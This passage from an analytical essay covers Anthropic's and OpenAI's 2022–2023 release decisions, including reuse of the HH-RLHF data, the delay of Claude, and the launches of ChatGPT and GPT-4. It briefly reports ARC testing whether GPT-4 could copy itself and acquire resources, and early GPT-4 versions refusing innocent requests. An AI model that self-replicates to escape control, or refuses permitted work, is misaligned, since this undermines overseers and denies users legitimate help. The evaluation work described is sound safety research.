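Meta then kept much of Anthropic's data in the final mixture. Llama 2 had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta trained the safety model on all of its own safety comparisons, all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and a small share of helpfulness data. It found no sign that the outside data did harm. Anthropic never released the weights of its own assistant, but its crowdworkers' judgements helped shape Llama 2's chat model, whose weights anyone could download.

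Meta would surely have built Llama 2 without this data, since it was already paying for its own comparisons. The data probably saved Meta some time at the start, but it is impossible to tell from the paper how much.

For researchers with less money, the dataset mattered more. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used about 170,000 of the comparisons to study reward models, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the base. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which tested a form of RLHF that needs less computing power, trained a reward model on the harmlessness comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four public preference datasets that earlier studies had often used, including Anthropic's.

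Other organisations have copied and redistributed the dataset. Google Dataset Search lists a sample that a team at Hugging Face had put online by February 2023. AIKosh, the Indian government's AI data portal, offers the dataset as *Anthropic HH-RLHF* under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and last updated its entry in August 2026. Only three people had downloaded it there by then, so the entry is weak evidence of current demand, but it illustrates how widely the data has spread and how little control Anthropic now has over it.

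### One paper, two readings

Anthropic called RLHF safety research, but critics saw it as capabilities research because it helps products sell. The April 2022 paper is a good test of this disagreement because each side can cite nearly all of it as support for its view.

On the safety reading, the paper took away developers' excuse that making a large model harmless would reduce its performance too much. It also showed that experiments on small models can mislead, since testing only those would have suggested that alignment training does damage. Further safety work followed. Constitutional AI reused the earlier paper's training process and red-teaming data, and tried to fix the evasiveness that paper had uncovered.

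Meta's use of the data also supports this reading. In spring 2023, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes, that the company never discussed whether other labs would pay attention to the safety work it published. That July, Meta reported that it had trained its safety reward model partly on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The argument that the paper is capabilities research relies on the paper's own words. The first result in the abstract is that the training improves performance on almost all the standard language tests. Bai and colleagues wrote that their methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models", and that behaving in an aligned way "is just another capability". They expected aligned models to be easier to use and deploy. Anthropic later defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems "generally better at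 any sort of task". A method that improves question answering, common sense and programming at once very nearly fits that definition.

Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, so it could have released only the harmlessness data. It released the helpfulness data first, and there was more than twice as much of it. A company building a commercial chatbot would want the helpfulness data most. However, the paper's main safety finding was about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness (a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless), and studying that conflict requires both kinds of data.

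Publishing the method revealed little new, because OpenAI had described nearly the same one a month before. Rivals did gain the data, the advice on weekly retraining, and further evidence that RLHF worked on large models.

The critics seem right to call the paper capabilities research. It fits any definition based on results, and Anthropic could call it something else only by looking at its purpose. But that doesn't make publishing it a mistake. The safety benefits were real, other labs used them, and the added acceleration was probably modest given what OpenAI had already disclosed. This argument applies only to this paper at that date, and Anthropic would have to make it again for each new method.

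Constitutional AI is a harder case for the policy because Anthropic published the method but also treated it as an early sign of the acceleration it wanted to avoid. In the same document that classifies Constitutional AI as alignment work, Anthropic warned that AI progress could become especially fast once AI systems help with AI research. It gave Constitutional AI as one of two examples of this already happening, because the method reduced the company's dependence on human feedback.

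Alignment science can also help make models more capable. Stanford researchers designed Hyena, an architecture meant to handle long texts with much less computation. They credited interpretability research with inspiring it and cited some of Anthropic's.

Matuschak objected more broadly that Anthropic said nothing about incentives. Its founders, funders and employees all stood to gain from going faster, and he thought a claim that they would resist that incentive needed a much fuller justification. The objection applies especially to the middle category, where the work that is easiest to defend as safety research is also work the company can sell.

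### The policy since 2023

Anthropic kept publishing in this middle category. In October 2023, seven months after setting out the policy, its researchers released *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a direct follow-up to the 2022 paper.

The policy was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, including the sentence about generally not publishing capabilities research. This is evidence that the company had not withdrawn the policy, but only weak evidence of how the company was applying it. The 2023 text doesn't list the papers held back or describe the outcomes of reviews, so outsiders can see what Anthropic published but have to trust the company about the rest.

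## The Claude model that Anthropic kept from the public in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant called Claude and decided not to release it. The company launched Claude publicly in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment in chatbots. Anthropic's leaders have since cited the delay as proof that the company will give up money for safety.

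The Claude delay appears to be a stronger case of restraint than GPT-2. OpenAI's stated worry about GPT-2 was misuse, whereas Anthropic presented its delay as part of an effort not to speed up the field. Anthropic also held back a product it might have sold, not just technical details. But nearly everything known about Anthropic's decision comes from the people who made it.

### From training to launch

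Accounts differ on when Claude was ready. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version in spring 2022. In a TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Perrigo (2024) wrote that the company had just finished training Claude in summer 2022. Perrigo spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, so the later date probably also came from inside the company.

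| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude, by its own account |
| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes its RLHF paper on a helpful and harmless assistant |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training Claude, by Perrigo's account, and Amodei decides not to release it |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Anthropic publishes *Constitutional AI* |
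| Early 2023 | A few partner companies test Claude privately |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic describes the 2022 decision and says it has begun deploying Claude |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude |

The two training dates may refer to different stages of the model. Feedback training happens in rounds, and Anthropic described retraining its assistants about once a week in its April 2022 paper, so it could have had a "first version" in the spring and a finished chatbot in the summer.

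The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Anthropic held Claude for roughly ten to twelve months if the delay is counted from spring. According to Perrigo, ChatGPT launched about three months after Amodei's decision, which places the decision around the end of August and makes the delay about six and a half months. Amodei later gave the figure as "roughly six months", so he seems to count from the summer.

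By that count, more than half of the delay came in the fifteen weeks between the launches of ChatGPT and Claude. Fear of being first can't have kept Claude off the market in January 2023, because ChatGPT was already out. For part of those fifteen weeks, Anthropic was testing Claude on a small scale, and its launch announcement mentioned a few months of private testing with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo.

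Anthropic was also fairly open about its research during these months. Any competitor who read the April and December papers knew that Anthropic could build a capable assistant with feedback training, although Anthropic did not explain in its 2023 statement how the assistants in those papers were related to Claude. So Anthropic mainly withheld the product, and with it the public demonstration that millions of people might want such an assistant.

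### How good the 2022 model was

Perrigo writes that Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, and that the team working on it was in awe. Anthropic's 2023 statement implies that the model was well ahead of any publicly available model when the company trained it, since it refers to a gap that had since narrowed. Neither source gives a test score or compares the model with a named rival.

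The closest measurements from that time are in the April 2022 paper, where feedback training improved the largest assistant's scores on most standard tests. They support the general claim that Anthropic had a good assistant that spring, but they don't show whether Claude was better than the InstructGPT models OpenAI was already selling, or by how much.

Reviews of the Claude that customers got in March 2023 can't establish how good the withheld model was either, because Anthropic had up to a year to keep training it and may have improved it considerably before launch. The withheld model's quality matters for judging the decision, because withholding a model that is only slightly better than its competitors sacrifices much less, and prevents much less, than withholding one that is clearly the best in the world.

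### Anthropic's reasons, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic first explained briefly why it had held Claude back in its March 2023 statement, in the paragraph that defines capabilities research. It wrote that it had decided to prioritise using Claude for safety research over deploying it publicly, and that it was now releasing Claude because the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

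The first of these sentences mentions only how to use a model, but its context seems to connect it to concerns about acceleration. It comes straight after Anthropic's explanation that it did not want to advance AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. The remark about the gap makes little sense otherwise, since a company that only wanted Claude for research would have no reason to care how far ahead of public models it was. However, the document's warning about competitive races does not mention Claude.

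By 2024, avoiding a race had become the main reason given for withholding the model. Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Perrigo wrote that Amodei had opted for more internal safety testing instead. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The comparison explains why Amodei thought a careful company would lose out in the market. It also shows how little one company can do in that position, since a prisoner who alone stays silent gets the worst result and doesn't change the other's incentives. Amodei concluded that he wanted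 to change the industry so that nobody faced the dilemma, which is a different goal from holding back a model.

Amodei told the story again in early 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the moderator remarked that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing and asked for specific examples. Amodei included the delay in releasing Claude among his. He said that Anthropic had been unsure of Claude's safety properties and unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". He thought the decision had real commercial consequences but set the company's culture.

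Amodei gave the fullest account in February 2026, after the podcast host Nikhil Kamath told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Amodei answered that Anthropic should be judged by its actions and gave the Claude decision as his first example. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to release its own. He called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, while the world gained a few months.

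Amodei also described the situation as "a one-time overhang". The Indian broadcaster NDTV, which reported the interview, explained this as Anthropic's temporary edge over others. Amodei's own words suggest that Anthropic's position was less favourable, because he said that a couple of other companies could also see the power of these models. If so, the public would remain unaware only as long as all of those companies kept quiet.

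These accounts don't contradict one another, because a company can have several reasons for one decision, and a two-sentence aside in a long policy statement would not list them all. But the emphasis moved from research to racing, and the commercial sacrifice, which the 2023 passage does not mention, became central. Both changes followed the success of ChatGPT, which made a race visible and showed how much a popular chatbot might be worth.

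Anthropic's accounts of the delay are most consistent about what would end it. In 2023 the company tied the release to the narrowing gap with public models, and in 2026 Amodei tied it to another company's launch. These conditions are almost the same, and a lab would choose them if it were worried about speeding up the field. A lab worried mainly about its model's safety would wait for test results, whatever its rivals were doing. This is the best reason to think that acceleration was a concern from the beginning and not something Amodei added later.

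This kind of restraint is limited, however, because a company that follows this rule won't start a race but will join one as soon as another company starts it. Claude was no safer after ChatGPT's launch, but releasing it could do less additional harm because the race Anthropic feared had already begun.

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was public and well documented. What outsiders can check is narrower than that suggests. Anyone can confirm that Claude came out after ChatGPT, and the papers of April and December 2022 are good evidence that Anthropic had working assistants months before. OpenAI's knowledge of Claude, which belongs to the story of ChatGPT's launch, bears on the same point. But the date of training, the strength of the model and above all the motive rest on Anthropic's word. Perrigo's article is independent reporting of what Anthropic's staff told him in 2024, which is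 not the same as independent evidence of what they thought in 2022. (Perrigo also disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME, had invested in Anthropic.)

### The delay as a costly signal

In October 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. They wanted to help policymakers convey their own intentions credibly and judge whether governments and companies mean what they say about AI. Most of the paper concerns governments. Its three case studies cover military AI, American efforts to promote AI that respects democratic values, and companies' releases of language models.

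A company can promise safety just as easily whether or not it intends to keep the promise. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner therefore looked for statements and actions that cost the sender something. They distinguished four kinds by when the sender pays and whether it can recover the cost. The middle column below gives their examples, and the right column applies the same idea to a chatbot.

| Kind of signal | Example in *Decoding Intentions* | What a chatbot developer might do |
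|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public commitment that is embarrassing or damaging to break | A public promise to test AI models | Promise in advance not to be the first to launch |
| Sunk costs: a price built in from the start | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | Pay for a long outside evaluation before launch |
| Installment costs: a price the sender keeps paying in the future | Continued verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | Keep a finished product off the market and lose revenue every month |
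| Reducible costs: a price paid up front that the sender can later offset | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Fund safety work that eventually makes the product easier to sell |

They classed the Claude delay as an installment cost. Anthropic had given up potential revenue by holding the model back, and they argued that it had done so to promote industry norms, with no plan to make up the loss by winning a larger market share later. In their view, the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused elsewhere.

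OpenAI was the contrasting example. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a long document describing the model's risks and the company's tests. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner accepted this as a real attempt to signal a commitment to safety that went beyond statements, but thought it had largely failed because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had conveyed the opposite message. According to CSET's summary, a sender's signals can reinforce or contradict one another.

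The logic of the Claude example is easier to test if one writes it down. Let $c$ be what a lab expects to lose by delaying, $b$ the value of the good reputation it expects to gain, and $v$ the value it places on not starting a race. A sincere lab delays if $b + v > c$. A lab that cares nothing about racing has $v = 0$, so it delays only if $b > c$. The delay tells an observer which kind of lab this is only when

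$$b < c < b + v$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delay would cost a lab $200 million and improve its reputation by an amount worth $50 million. A cynical lab would launch, but a lab that valued avoiding a race at $300 million would wait, so observers could learn something about the lab's motives from a delay. If the lab had no product ready to launch, however, waiting would cost it almost nothing. Both kinds of lab would then wait, and observers couldn't tell them apart.

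The relevant cost is the one Anthropic expected in 2022. Perrigo wrote that the decision had likely cost the company billions of dollars, but that judgement came after ChatGPT's success. In summer 2022 no company had a chatbot with an audience close to the one ChatGPT later gained, and a cautious forecaster might have expected a modest launch and little revenue.

If Amodei really feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race, he must have expected it to attract a lot of attention and presumably make a lot of money, since a product that hardly anyone notices would not start one. But this argument is circular, because it assumes his fear was genuine, and the size of the sacrifice was supposed to be evidence of that.

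A signal also has to reach its audience, and the policymakers who were meant to learn from Anthropic's restraint did not know about it in 2022. Anthropic had made no public promise to hold Claude back, so it could have launched on any day without embarrassment. When it described the decision in a March 2023 statement, the delay was nearly over and nobody outside could verify what the company had given up by waiting. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner relied on that same statement for their account of the motive.

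Their reading may still hold. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An action taken privately, for its own sake, can be better evidence of character than one performed for an audience. But that evidence depends on a reliable record of what happened, and for Claude the record is mostly Anthropic's own. A promise that limits what a company can do later is easier for outsiders to use as evidence because they can watch whether the company keeps it. Anthropic moved in that direction later in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, complained to Perrigo that such pledges were voluntary and could easily give way to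 the profit motive.

Anthropic may have been able to reduce the commercial cost of holding Claude back, rather than simply paying it over time. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to "show in business that a safer technology makes more money". If that bet succeeded, a reputation for restraint would recover some of the money that restraint had lost. The company does seem to have attracted investment. Fortune (2023) reported in September 2023, six months after Claude's launch, that Anthropic had raised billions from investors including Google, Salesforce and Amazon. Although the loss from waiting may well have been large, Anthropic found another way to grow. Amodei said the lead it lost was in consumer AI, and in the same 2026 interview he described Anthropic as "an enterprise company" whose job is to serve other companies.

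### Altman, Toner and the OpenAI board

*Decoding Intentions* criticised OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT and praised a competitor. It would probably have attracted little notice outside policy circles if Toner, who co-wrote it, had not also been a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit whose directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

In an email seen by The New York Times, Altman criticised Toner over the paper and argued that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company, according to Futurism's summary of the report. What he did next is disputed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays The New Yorker's account from a source familiar with the events, who said that Altman spoke to other directors one at a time about replacing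 Toner. According to the source, the directors compared notes and found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal.

Altman reportedly admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. He considered the discussions a normal and healthy boardroom debate, and thought some directors lacked experience.

In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Pressure from OpenAI's staff and from Microsoft, its largest investor, brought him back within five days, and Toner lost her board seat. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* that Toner spoke publicly about the episode the next month and accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her.

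In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner attributed the board's dismissal of Altman to a long breakdown of trust. She said that after years of what she saw as misleading explanations, the four directors had decided they could not believe what Altman told them. Matters came to a head after the paper, which included a paragraph about Claude, but by her account the argument over it was only the latest example of the problem.

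The affair made Anthropic's delay much better known, but it adds little evidence about the delay itself. Altman's reported objections concerned the damage to OpenAI and the timing. In these reports he did not dispute the claim that Anthropic had held Claude back, although he had good reason to, and this is mild support for the basic facts. Toner's judgement is more credible because she was praising a rival of the company she helped to govern, against her institutional interest, but less credible because, by her own account, she had distrusted Altman for some time.

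### Other explanations for the delay

Even if Anthropic had Claude in 2022, a sceptic could doubt that holding it back was much of a choice. A team of 50 can train an impressive model without being able to keep it running for a large number of users. Perrigo described Anthropic that summer as a startup of roughly 50 people that had launched the year before, and Claude was its first product. OpenAI already had paying customers, an interface for serving them and experience of dealing with misuse.

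The fifteen weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and Claude fit this explanation well. Anthropic's stated reason for waiting had largely disappeared by early December 2022, because OpenAI had shown the public what a chatbot could do. If Anthropic had had a finished product, it could have released it before Christmas. Its private testing in early 2023 suggests that it was still getting the product ready.

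Anthropic might also have held Claude back out of caution. Amodei said at CFR that the company had been unsure of Claude's safety properties, and a developer with that worry would test with a few partners first, whatever its competitors did. Lack of money was probably not the obstacle, since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. Anthropic seems to have been able to afford a small launch to a few paying customers.

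Anthropic could have been both unready to launch and holding back by choice. A company that has decided not to launch has no reason to hire a product team, so the lack of one in 2022 could as easily be a result of the decision as its cause. I think the evidence best fits a mixture of the two, in which Anthropic's leaders did worry about starting a race and found it easier to act on that worry because they were not in a position to launch on a large scale anyway.

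Another suspicion is that the story has grown because it is useful to Anthropic. Perrigo reported that many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and thought Amodei more credible for it. Those people mattered to the company because several early employees and funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative methods to work out how to do the most good and whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. With backers like these, Anthropic would have lost less support by being cautious than an ordinary startup would, and gained more. Amodei also told the story in 2025 and 2026 when asked whether Anthropic's talk of safety was sincere.

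*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. A delay is quite easy to fake in retrospect, because many companies launch late and any of them can later say the delay was deliberate.

The timing of Anthropic's first account counts somewhat against the idea that it invented the motive. The company gave the decision two sentences in the middle of a long document, in a passage about research categories, whereas a publicity campaign would probably have made it more prominent. But Anthropic published the document six days before launching Claude, when it had begun to need customers and an explanation for coming second. The later emphasis on commercial sacrifice looks more like a story polished in the retelling, even if every part of it is true.

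Records from 2022 could largely settle the matter. If, before 30 November, Amodei and his colleagues discussed the danger of starting a race, that should appear in their emails, board minutes or planning documents. Statements from former employees with no remaining stake in the company would also help, particularly from anyone who argued unsuccessfully for a launch.

Evidence of launch preparations would help show how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. A cancelled launch date, computing power reserved for customers or a rejected commercial offer would suggest that it could have released the model sooner. If the company started building a product only in December 2022, it would appear to have given up much less. Safety test results from that autumn would show whether Anthropic found faults it needed to fix, and whether it had fixed them by March.

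Dated scores comparing the 2022 model with the InstructGPT models then on sale might be the most informative evidence. If Claude was far ahead, Anthropic gave up a rare commercial opportunity. If it was about as good, the company had less to lose by waiting, and the public would have learned less from a release.

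## OpenAI's launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4

Anthropic and OpenAI were each holding back a model when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had finished training the stronger GPT-4 in August but did not launch it until 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude. OpenAI gave fear of a race as one reason it took so long to launch GPT-4, but its launch of ChatGPT had already started one by then.

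### Two weeks to launch a chatbot

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project to build a model that could search the internet and write answers. Its developers liked the conversational format and put a similar interface on GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four OpenAI employees, reports that the team had low expectations and considered chatbots a backwater. OpenAI had shown one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest, and Meta had just withdrawn a bot called Galactica after it made up research. About 50 friends and relatives tried a ChatGPT prototype, and only around 10% of them used it every day.

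The team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Some members wanted to wait for something more polished, or to build the chatbot on GPT-4. Two employees told The Verge that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had the deciding vote. He wanted a general chatbot and an early launch, and Altman agreed with him about the timing. Both thought it was important to let people use AI soon.

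The order to launch still surprised many staff. According to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023), an executive told them in mid-November to release a free chatbot in two weeks, although the company had spent all year working towards GPT-4. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Most of the system already existed, but nobody had tested its security, so the team spent much of the two weeks looking for ways to abuse it.

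OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a short series of tweets from Altman. Many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel (quoted in Willison, 2023). The article also says that staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge's interviewees remembered a poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

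People who expect 50,000 users have little reason to worry about starting an arms race, and none of these accounts describes anyone at OpenAI raising that worry before the launch. OpenAI's low expectations also complicate Anthropic's account. Amodei says he feared that releasing a similar product that summer would start a race, while experienced people at OpenAI expected theirs to get little attention. He may have judged better, or he may have been thinking about how rival labs, rather than the public, would react.

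### How ChatGPT differed from models already on sale

ChatGPT was a modest technical step. OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT and trained it by nearly the same method, starting from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. The main change was in the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. For the reward model, trainers ranked alternative versions of randomly chosen messages from their conversations with the chatbot.

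Customers could already buy access to a similar model. On Monday of the same week, OpenAI had announced text-davinci-003, another model in the GPT-3.5 series. According to a post by the data company Scale, cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, text-davinci-003 had gone through full RLHF. Its predecessor had only been trained to imitate good answers, some written by people and some by models.

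ChatGPT mostly added convenience. It was free, ran on an ordinary web page, and could handle follow-up questions. Fortune compared it to Netscape Navigator, the 1994 browser that introduced most people to the web four years after the first browsers appeared. According to *Supremacy*, a book that covers OpenAI's work in this period, most of the public did not realise in early 2022 how sophisticated the company's language models were becoming, although OpenAI had started testing more advanced models related to GPT-3.

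There was therefore an overhang even though the technology was not secret, as software developers had been paying to use it for months. ChatGPT closed the gap by showing the technology to the wider public, which suggests that a lab worried about acceleration should consider a model's ease of use as carefully as its capability.

OpenAI said it launched ChatGPT to collect feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It described the launch as iterative deployment, said that lessons from earlier models had shaped the safeguards, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports of bad behaviour. It did not discuss how competitors might respond. It described the training method in a few paragraphs but did not release the weights or the data.

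### The rumour about Claude

Several journalists have linked the hurry to OpenAI's competitors. Willison read Roose's column and concluded, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The Verge also mentioned reports that some of the team feared rivals would launch first, although its own interviewees put more weight on Schulman's views.

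Hao and Warzel wrote that rumours had spread inside OpenAI in 2022 that a rival, Anthropic, was developing a chatbot. Three people who worked at OpenAI at the time told them that in November its leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks.

The deadline is the best circumstantial evidence that competition mattered. If OpenAI had only wanted feedback, it would not have needed to launch just after a national holiday, with a better model a few months from release. The rumour is also plausible, since Anthropic's April 2022 paper had already shown that Anthropic could build an assistant.

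The rumour went round the office before the decision, but it did not necessarily cause it. Google and other large companies were also developing chatbots, so a general fear of being second is not evidence that Anthropic in particular prompted the launch. Schulman and Altman had their own reason for launching early, which fits OpenAI's years-long policy of iterative deployment. Staff who thought ChatGPT might flop can't have believed that beating Anthropic by a few weeks would matter very much. The rumour probably affected the date more than the decision to release a chatbot at all.

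Some people on internet forums have speculated that someone leaked a private demonstration of Claude to OpenAI. Neither The Atlantic nor The Verge reported such a leak, and forum posts alone are not enough to establish that it happened.

If the rumour did speed up ChatGPT, then Claude helped to start a race even though Anthropic had kept it from the public to avoid one. The effect was probably limited to a few months, because OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 anyway. But Amodei claims only that Anthropic's restraint gained the world a few months, and bringing ChatGPT forward from early spring to November could have cancelled much of that gain. To prevent the rumour, Anthropic would have had to hide Claude's existence, which would have been hard while publishing research on how to train such an assistant.

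### Google, Microsoft and other competitors

ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Two months after the launch it had more than 30 million, according to Roose's sources. A widely repeated estimate put the number at 100 million, but it relied on traffic data from browser extensions, and Willison thought the lower figure much more reliable.

Google declared a "code red". The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) opens with Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, summoning four employees on a Friday afternoon shortly before Christmas. The article draws on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, as well as company documents and recordings. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023), the reporters wrote that Google and other technology giants were already developing systems that could chat like a person,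 but that fear of rogue chatbots and of legal and economic trouble had slowed them down. After ChatGPT, these fears mattered less than the wish to be first or biggest.

Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* lists the main results: Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, Google hurried to release its chatbot Bard, and Chinese technology companies began building their own. Baidu was planning a chatbot for March 2023, according to a Reuters report that Roose cited, and Google launched Bard that month. Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT, since Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner and supplied the computers that trained GPT-3.5. But the timing and the newspaper's interviews are strong evidence that ChatGPT changed what Google was willing to release.

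The companies reacted this way because ChatGPT made staying out of the market look more dangerous than releasing a flawed product. Technical secrets had little to do with it. Google did not need OpenAI's blog post to learn how to build a chatbot, and OpenAI had already published the details of RLHF in the InstructGPT paper. If OpenAI had kept its training method secret and still launched ChatGPT, the reaction would probably have been much the same.

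Critics of the launch thought its main harm was a loss of caution. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom" in *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, an article the institute republished. She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people would misuse them. Toner criticized ChatGPT on similar grounds.

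In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hao traced the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 to the release of ChatGPT. She said OpenAI had always had drama, but far less had depended on it before ChatGPT's release.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 before the launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about halfway through the period in which it was keeping GPT-4 in-house.

| Date | Event |
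|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside testers |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI gives staff two weeks to release a chatbot |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a new Bing chatbot to testers, without saying that it runs on GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs internal adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 |
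| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |

The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. "Finished training" almost certainly means the end of pretraining, because a good deal of feedback training came later. For example, to reduce false statements, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong, which it could not have had before December. The August 2022 model therefore differed from the one customers got in March 2023.

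OpenAI spent part of the interval on testing, and had more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk attack early versions of the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without help, and found that early versions could not. But ARC had no access to the final model and could not train the versions it had for the task, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both. ARC also considered the testing insufficient "for many reasons", according to a statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*.

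The rest of the work was mostly feedback training. OpenAI used RLHF and added "rule-based reward models", in which a copy of GPT-4 grades answers against a written rubric. The grader might classify an answer as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. OpenAI gave extra reward for refusing prompts it knew to be harmful. It also discouraged refusals on prompts it knew to be safe, because early versions of GPT-4 had started turning down innocent requests. Like Constitutional AI, this approach uses a model as the judge.

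According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was about 60%, up from 30% for an earlier version. People preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts from OpenAI's users. These gains made the model both safer and easier to sell, so it is impossible to say how many of the seven months OpenAI would have spent on them if it had cared only about revenue. After ARC's tests, OpenAI also made GPT-4 better at solving problems and able to handle longer texts, so part of the seven months went to ordinary product development.

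For part of that time, the public was using GPT-4 without knowing it. On the day of the launch, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing chatbot had been running on the model for five weeks, since February.

Copies of the system card differ on how long OpenAI spent on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. The version quoted soon after the card's release gave eight months. The copy on OpenAI's website and the latest version of the technical report both give six, and both have a footnote, missing from the eight-month text, saying that some safety work began earlier. OpenAI therefore seems to have lowered the figure and added the footnote at the same time, and six months is its current figure. The period from early August to 14 March is a little over seven months.

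### The forecast of acceleration risk

In Section 2.12 of the system card, headed "Acceleration", OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about how developing and deploying systems like GPT-4 could affect AI research elsewhere. It was particularly concerned that racing dynamics could lead to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and "accelerated AI timelines", which it collectively called "acceleration risk". OpenAI gave this risk as "one of the reasons" for its six months of work before launch.

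The definition covers how a race changes developers' behaviour as well as how soon they reach a given capability, so a launch that made rivals careless without making them faster would count. As background, OpenAI cited *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams racing to build advanced AI can skimp on safety to gain speed. In that model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which would be an argument for secrecy. In ChatGPT's case, however, a vague rumour about a rival may have been enough to make OpenAI hurry.

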